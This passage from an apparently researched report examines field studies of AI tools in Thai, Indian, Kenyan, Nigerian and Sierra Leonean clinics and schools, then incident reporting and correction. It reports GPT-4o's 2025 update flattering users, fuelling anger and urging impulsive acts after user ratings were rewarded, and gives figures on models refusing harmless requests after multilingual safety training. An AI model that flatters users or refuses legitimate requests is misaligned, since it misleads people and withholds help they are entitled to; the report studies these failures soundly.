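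Developers already store many of these conversations and search them for users who break the rules. If they also checked whether the model asked for a syrup's strength, the result would be one percentage per language, which reveals much less than a written description of what people talk about in that language. This check does not justify storing conversations for longer or ending zero-retention agreements. A health service that keeps its own records could do the count itself and send the developer only the result.

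## Field studies of AI tools in clinics and schools abroad

Usage records seldom show whether a patient recovered or a pupil understood the lesson. Researchers have gone to clinics and classrooms to find this out for a handful of AI tools, and they usually found problems that earlier testing had missed.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent by catching the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google's image-recognition model spotted the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

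For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying Google's model for reading eye scans. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones rather than give an unreliable result. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing pictures, and they were annoyed at having to send away people whose eyes looked healthy. They also had to upload the pictures to Google's software, and one nurse said that a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

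In Heeks's terms, the design assumed technology and processes that the clinics did not have. The nurses noticed straight away because rejected pictures were obvious, and Google's researchers were there to hear about it. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team then had eye specialists review each rejected picture alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This spared some people an unnecessary trip, but it took up specialists' time, which the model was supposed to save.

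The model was good at diagnosis. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists reading the same pictures caught 85%. Both had about the same rate of false alarms. Retinal Physician, a publication for eye doctors, reports that between 8% and 39% of pictures in Thailand were rejected, so the rejection rate seems to have varied a good deal.

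Google's later experience in India suggests that hearing about the rejected pictures was not enough to get rid of them. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the model after it had screened about 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. They drew pictures at random about once a quarter and had three American eye doctors grade each one. Among the gradable pictures, the model caught 97% of the severe cases. It rejected 20.9% of the 4,537 pictures, but the doctors found only 13.1% impossible to grade, so at least 351 of the 947 rejected pictures were good enough for a doctor to read.

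Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, explain that the company set the threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses, and that each hospital could in principle have its own setting. There is a real trade-off here, because a model that accepts blurred pictures will miss more disease. But the costs fall on different people. A missed case damages the developer's reputation as well as the patient's sight, while an unnecessary referral mostly costs the patient a day's work. By this stage Google had known about the problem for years, so the remaining rejections look more like a choice about that trade-off than a lack of information. (The Indian and Thai figures come from different cameras and patients, so they cannot show whether the model itself improved.)

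### A second opinion for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the notes on a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section. The clinician sees a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge. Penda, the deployer, wrote Kenyan guidelines and details of its own clinics into the model's instructions.

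In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025, Penda gave the new automatic version to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

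| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, with tool | Reduction from March, with coaching | Reduction in first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% |

The first two columns cover the period with coaching. Their figures follow from the published reductions and the number of errors Penda would avoid in a year. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance.

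Penda had tested the tool thoroughly before that month. Its staff had found and fixed a fault in which closing one red alert could set off another. But they missed that the tool became very slow when many clinicians used it at once, a problem that could appear only in wide use. Penda discovered this by sending people to sit with clinicians at every clinic, where they saw advice arriving too late to be useful. Engineers rewrote the software so that answers came back in under three seconds on average. Clinicians also reported, in surveys and group discussions, that the tool called for tests their clinics could not do, and Penda changed its instructions to the model. The share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7%.

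Clinicians were still ignoring the alerts. The tool also ran silently for a comparison group of clinicians, who could not see its alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing clinicians the alerts was making almost no difference. Some were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. From March, Penda arranged for respected colleagues to coach them to type during the visit, and told each clinician how they compared with the others. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other.

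The coaching may not explain the better results in the table, because the faster software and the new instructions arrived at around the same time and Penda did not assign coaching at random. The estimates for the two periods are also imprecise enough to overlap. The comparison does show that the same model, in the same clinics, can have little effect one month and a noticeably larger effect the next.

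During the first month, a clinician with access to the tool saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who later died. GPT-4o produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. A test of the model's medical knowledge would have counted this case as a success, but at that time the alerts did not appear reliably on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician ever saw them.

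### Better notes and the same recovery rate

The doctors in that study judged written notes, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to make fuller, and this may have affected their ratings. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were no better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A second trial, run mostly by outside researchers, therefore measured what happened to patients.

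Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025, again giving the tool to a random half of the clinicians. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The notes were again clearly better with the tool, and the experts found no sign that it had caused serious harm, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

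An average like this can hide individual successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician credits the tool with helping catch a baby's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

Clinicians still often disregarded the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases and partly followed it in 57%, and the experts thought the decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why it found so little effect.

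The two studies suggest why so few medical failures lead to complaints. Doctors found a treatment error in about half of the visits in the first study, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the second. The definitions differ, but most patients evidently get better whether or not the treatment was right. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). The researchers suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they want. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a product works, as it was with the owners of the Indian stoves.

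Experts who review only a health worker's notes cannot take account of anything the worker missed or chose not to write down, as Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, they gave health workers a second opinion from o1-mini, an older OpenAI model. Doctors at the clinics examined the same patients and assessed the care plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced, and laboratories tested for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections. Abaluck and colleagues report that the health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice. A developer could collect both of those figures from a distance, but checking whether the new prescriptions were any better required a doctor to see the patients in person.

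### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

The best result among these studies comes from a trial in 12 government-supported schools, described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial included 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer for about 90 minutes a week. After eight weeks, an outside company tested all the pupils in maths.

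Classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the comparison classes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the study can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the devices and paired work, and some of the gain could come from novelty.

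Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit rose by 0.195 with each additional standard deviation in a pupil's first score. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below it gained almost nothing, about 0.06.

It was hard to tell from the conversations that the weaker pupils were getting little out of Gemini's tutoring. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, and 97% of them were on topic. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76% of its messages and gave away the solution in 2%, so by those measures it did what its designers wanted. The problem showed up only when pupils' maths test results from before and after were compared. Because two pupils shared each device, even a careful reader of the transcripts would have had trouble telling which of them was learning.

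Teachers in group interviews mentioned gaps in pupils' reading and computer experience, which are a likely explanation. Google and Fab AI also suspect that reading, computer skills and motivation are the main barriers, and plan to link particular tutoring moves to test results in later trials. They report no changes to the tutor in response. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the trial, but this was a general upgrade.

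### Farm advice in Urdu and Gikuyu

Evidence on farming is thinner. *Kissan-Dost* (2026), Urdu for "farmer's friend", tested a WhatsApp chatbot that turns readings from field sensors into advice, such as when to water cotton. At each of two sites, the researchers observed farmers for 15 days, then gave them a dashboard of the sensor readings for 15 days, and then the chatbot for 15 days. Farmers had largely stopped looking at the dashboard by its second week, but they used the chatbot nearly every day. They also acted on its advice, for example by delaying watering or correcting acidity.

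The dashboard result is more instructive than the chatbot result. The readings came from the same fields, and a laboratory test of the sensors would have found nothing wrong, but the farmers gradually stopped using the dashboard, like the unhappy customers Hirschman describes. The researchers knew this because they were watching two sites closely. The chatbot's success is less certain because it was always tested last, and 15 days is too short to tell whether the farmers would have tired of it too.

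Translation errors can also go unnoticed, even when developers monitor the model. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a group of early farm-advice chatbots, most of which translate the farmer's question into English, generate an answer in English and translate it back. It reports that the language software still works poorly in very low-resource languages, such as Gikuyu in Kenya, and needs to better handle the local words farmers use for crops, pests and diseases. Suppose the software confuses the Gikuyu name of one pest with another. The English model would receive a sensible question and give a sensible answer, so its developer would see nothing odd in the records, but the farmer would spray for the wrong insect. Testing the software is also difficult because Gikuyu has no standard spelling to score a transcript against.

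Better evidence is coming on one such tool, Farmer.Chat. 60 Decibels (2025) and Digital Green, which makes the tool, interviewed 450 Kenyan farmers about it. A randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages will run until March 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. Because the trial compares whole villages, it could also include farmers who stopped using the tool.

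### Why the studied sites are the easy ones

Researchers can only study places that let them in, and these usually have a partner organisation, money and people who keep good records. Penda is an extreme case. It had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier reminder system had helped raise its clinicians' adherence to national guidelines from the Kenyan norm of 40% to over 90%. Its managers could look up every alert and what the clinician did next. In Sierra Leone, the project trained the teachers for a day, and 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours of use it had asked for. Google and Fab AI note that take-up of new tools often stays around 5% when people are left to use them on their own.

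This does not necessarily make the tools look better than they are. Agweyu and colleagues argue that Penda's high standards left little to improve, and that a worse clinic might benefit more from the same tool. That is plausible, but a worse clinic would also have fewer people able to spot bad advice. The experts judged about 4% of the red alerts they reviewed to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The net effect on patients elsewhere could therefore be better or worse than at Penda.

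The bias is much clearer for feedback, because in most of these studies the researchers themselves were part of the feedback loop. They heard the Thai nurses' complaints, sat beside the Kenyan clinicians and tested the pupils. A clinic that buys the same product has no such researchers on hand. Google has licensed its eye model to three partners in India and Thailand, which aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years, and a nurse frustrated by rejected pictures will presumably complain to one of them. The feedback gap at the studied sites is therefore probably close to the smallest these tools will have anywhere.

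With coaching and repairs, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors in every 1,000 visits, according to Penda's own figures. At the first month's rate, it would have prevented about 24. A health ministry that bought the tool because of the published result, but had nobody to shadow clinicians or fix slow software, might get a third of the benefit it expected and have no way of finding out.

In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to ordinary conditions by testing the Kano tool "out of the box", without local tailoring, because many health workers already use chatbots that way. The Kano study still had researchers and extra doctors on site. The Indian eye study comes closer in another respect, because Brant and colleagues drew their pictures from routine screenings at 45 sites over more than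 four years, without needing an observer beside the camera. But all 45 sites were part of the work of one large partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals. A developer could go further by choosing sites at random from a list of all its tool's users, including those that have never contacted it, and paying someone local to measure results there a year after installation.

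## How failures are reported and corrected

Most people use AI models with no researcher present, so developers depend on their own tests, users' ratings and whatever complaints arrive to learn about failures. In April 2025, these sources were enough for OpenAI to withdraw a bad ChatGPT update within days, although users' ratings had helped cause the problem.

### A correction within a week

The update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement OpenAI published the same week.

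| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded, after two days of monitoring, that the model was misbehaving, and late that night added instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Part of ChatGPT's post-training rewards answers that score well on several measures, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, OpenAI added a measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

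An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight given to ratings,

score = (1 − *w*) × main measure + *w* × user ratings

When *w* is 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one scores 0.66. When *w* is 0.4, their scores are 0.68 and 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one-third, so a company can train a model to flatter people without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

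OpenAI had checked the model in four ways before release. The results of its automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Its safety tests mostly concerned users with bad intentions. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, possibly because it flattered them. The only warning came from the expert staff who try out each model by hand. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for flattery.

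OpenAI released the model mainly because it misread the evidence it had, and it later called the decision "the wrong call". It had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and its own staff had noticed something odd, but it gave more weight to the good ratings.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the ratings looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction, and to let some volunteers try new models early.

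### If the fault had appeared in one small language

What follows is inference. Suppose the same update had made ChatGPT flatter people only in an imaginary language, L, used in 1% of conversations.

The staff who tried the model by hand would have noticed the flattery only if one of them was fluent in L. The automated tests would have missed it, as they did in English.

User ratings are a weak signal in L even for faults that users dislike. Say that thumbs-down ratings rise from 20% to 30% of all ratings in L and stay at 20% everywhere else. The overall share rises only to 20.1%, which nobody would notice. A developer that looks at L separately still needs enough ratings to rule out chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that compares the old and new models needs about

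*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

ratings of each model, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two thumbs-down shares. Here *n* is about 290. If each model in the trial gets 1% of conversations and users rate one conversation in 50, the traffic figures from the earlier calculation imply that the main language supplies enough ratings in about ten hours. L needs about three weeks.

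Even that delay assumes a fault that users dislike. With flattery, more ratings in L would only have made the update look better.

After the release, OpenAI learned of the problem from usage data and internal signals, including user feedback, and thanked the people who had spoken up. Some feedback would have come from L too, but much less. Employees who use ChatGPT in English would have seen nothing wrong, and few of them would have seen complaints posted online in L.

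OpenAI's main remedy, restoring the old version, would also have suited L badly. It would have removed the update's improvements from the other 99% of conversations to fix a fault in one small market. It also requires an earlier version without the fault. GPT-4o's flattery appeared suddenly, so people could compare the model with the previous week's version. The question about the syrup's strength had never existed in Kazakh, so there was no change to alert anyone and no better version to restore.

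### Where a report can go

A parent who did suspect the chatbot could give the answer a thumbs-down. This is quick and needs no English, but the developer can't learn from a bare rating that the dose was wrong. People also tend to rate an answer when they read it, which here is before the child has taken the medicine.

Outside the company, anybody can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI set up. It holds more than 2,000 reports of tangible harm from AI systems in use, many of them news articles. A case from Kazakhstan is therefore more likely to get in if a journalist has covered it, preferably in a language the editors read. Incident counts by country probably reflect press coverage as well as harm, so a low count for Kazakhstan would be poor evidence that chatbots do little damage there.

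Formal channels are meant for much rarer events. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that governments define reportable incidents narrowly, because a broad definition would bury serious reports under trivial ones. That worry is reasonable, given how many false alarms the automated judge raised in the earlier calculation. For less serious events, the Forum recommends that companies share information voluntarily.

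But the Forum's sharing agreement is narrow too. Its six participants (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange information about flaws in their models, attacks on them and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. That would include a trick for getting past safeguards by writing in Hausa, but probably not an ordinary wrong dose in Kazakh, although the missing question is arguably a flaw in how the model is supposed to work. The Forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements, but does not describe them.

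The Forum also warns that being able to receive reports doesn't mean being able to act on them. Ration-card applicants in Kerala faced this problem when the state put the form online without changing the back office.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Before the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed AI companies' arrangements for reporting serious incidents and found no information about any at OpenAI.

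The law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents through a portal run by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

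Few failures are serious enough to qualify. The National Law Review lists the kinds that do:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round safety controls.

The legal text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a hundred overdoses in separate homes would probably not count. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the definition also leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

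The reporting section sets no limit on where the harm occurs, so a large enough disaster in Kazakhstan would apparently count. But the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, and a company that never looks at its Kazakh conversations will have nothing to report. Even if the developer does report a serious incident, a Kazakh health ministry may go on using the model without learning of it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the provision that lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies doesn't mention foreign governments. From January 2027 the office must publish yearly summaries, but these will contain only anonymised totals.

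European law is less settled. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force postpone the duties for many high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety rules cover. Under the amendments, companies whose systems run on their own general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator.

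The changes Orrick describes do not settle whether harm outside the EU counts. For high-risk systems, the Act directs reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, so a report about an incident in Kazakhstan has no obvious recipient. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. That duty does not mention a place, so it might cover harm abroad. Under either duty, if one child overdosed after a parent followed a chatbot's advice, the developer could well decide that the model had not caused the incident.

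### The New Delhi commitments

The voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies endorsed at India's AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, come closer to addressing ordinary mistakes in small languages. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names 11 of these companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

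The companies promised to publish anonymised totals on how people use AI, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The totals are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. They could show that many Kazakh parents ask about medicine, but not how often the answers are wrong.

The companies also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry responsible, which described the aim as "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". According to The Asia Group, only the promise on usage data has a deadline. Without a date, a list of languages or a minimum score, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company had kept its promise on testing. The Asia Group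 expects companies to report progress through existing arrangements such as the Hiroshima AI Process, in which they describe their own practices.

So far, little public work can be clearly credited to the commitments. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced locally relevant tests with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. In July, the Frontier Model Forum, most of whose members signed the commitments, published advice on multilingual testing, but it concerned weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic has kept publishing figures on how people use Claude, but it was already doing so in 2025.

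Opinions of the commitments differ. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control over AI, all of which people at the summit had urgently discussed.

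Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the commitment on testing but worry that it will become a box-checking exercise. They cite a Microsoft Research survey of existing tests, which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. They want independent evaluators to do some of the testing, and developers to publish detailed results and tell the communities they consulted what has improved and by how much.

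That last demand addresses the largest gap in the commitments. A company that published its usage figures and tested its model in Kazakh would have kept both promises, even if it found that the question was missing and did not add it.

### Instructions, filters and retraining

Once a developer decides to act, an instruction is usually the quickest fix, as it was for OpenAI on that Sunday night. Someone could write "ask for the strength of any liquid medicine before giving a dose" in English and add it to every conversation in the developer's app within hours. The model might follow it less reliably in Kazakh, though, so someone would have to check. The instruction also wouldn't automatically reach users of other companies' products, because those companies write their own.

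A filter that blocked any answer giving a dose without asking about strength would leave the parent with no answer. It would also have to work in Kazakh, and Sabadin and colleagues found that moderation systems did worse than native speakers in most of the languages they tested.

Retraining changes the model itself, so every product that adopts the new version benefits. The main worry is that retraining may do harm elsewhere, especially by making the model refuse innocent requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested for this harm after safety training in many languages.

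The researchers first had to get enough training material, which was hard because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. They had a model replace the dangerous words in 2,500 English requests with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance". The model could then translate the rest and fill in the blanks in the new language, using dangerous words to make requests that a chatbot should refuse and innocent words to make similar ones that it should answer. They did this in 44 languages, and some requests named local groups, places and events.

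The researchers then trained several small open models in two stages. The models first imitated good refusals and answers, and then learned from pairs of their own answers to prefer the better one. The table shows how four finished chat models changed. The two middle columns come from a separate set of requests, which the researchers prepared in 60 languages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
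|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63% → 51% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80% → 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84% → 69% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83% → 76% |

All four models answered fewer harmful requests. Both versions of Apertus also refused fewer harmless ones, while Llama hardly changed and Olmo refused about seven times as many. The second stage of training considerably reduced refusals of harmless requests, which had stood at 14% for Llama and 28% for Olmo after the first stage alone.

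Languages that were not in the training material improved almost as much as those that were. This result is more encouraging than the earlier ones for English-only training and suggests that a developer could protect some languages for which it has no safety data by training on many others.

These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers made the test requests in the same way as the training requests, so the models may partly have learned to recognise the pattern. On an outside multilingual test of toxic language, Llama and the older Apertus got slightly worse after training, while the other two models improved. On an outside test of harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 5% to 25%, although the researchers' automated judge classified about a fifth of those requests as harmful.

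An automated judge also produced the figures in the two middle columns, and such judges have weaknesses in many languages. People fluent in the languages reviewed a sample of the requests and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals counted against the models may have been sensible.

Some developers already come close to building models that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. On the same requests, translated from English, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-27B answered only 0.4% of the harmful ones and refused 3.5% of the harmless ones, though it refused 17% of the harmless ones in a second set. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered equally few harmful requests but refused 32% of the harmless ones in the first set. If developers published only the figures for harmful requests, the two models would look equally good.

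The drop in maths scores may matter most to a company. The share of problems Llama solved fell by 15 percentage points after training, and customers in the company's largest markets would notice that much sooner than safer answers in Kazakh. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training material they mixed in partly caused the drop, so a developer with better material might avoid much of the loss, though it would still have to spend time checking that it had.

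### What local staff can add

Training a model to refuse would not help the Kazakh parent, who needs an answer. The same method could produce more useful examples, with blanks for the medicine, its strength and the child's age. But in Neuwinger and colleagues' study, one language model compiled the local references for each language and another checked them. If neither model had information about the 250-milligram syrup, the syrup would not have appeared in the training examples.

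People who know the market can supply such facts. Bhatia and colleagues describe a set of tests called Samiksha, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, developed with Indian community health workers. The workers explained which terms people use when asking about health and how long they like answers to be. Pharmacists in Almaty could supply similar facts about doses.

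A correction needs to be rechecked whenever the model changes, because any update can undo it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year.
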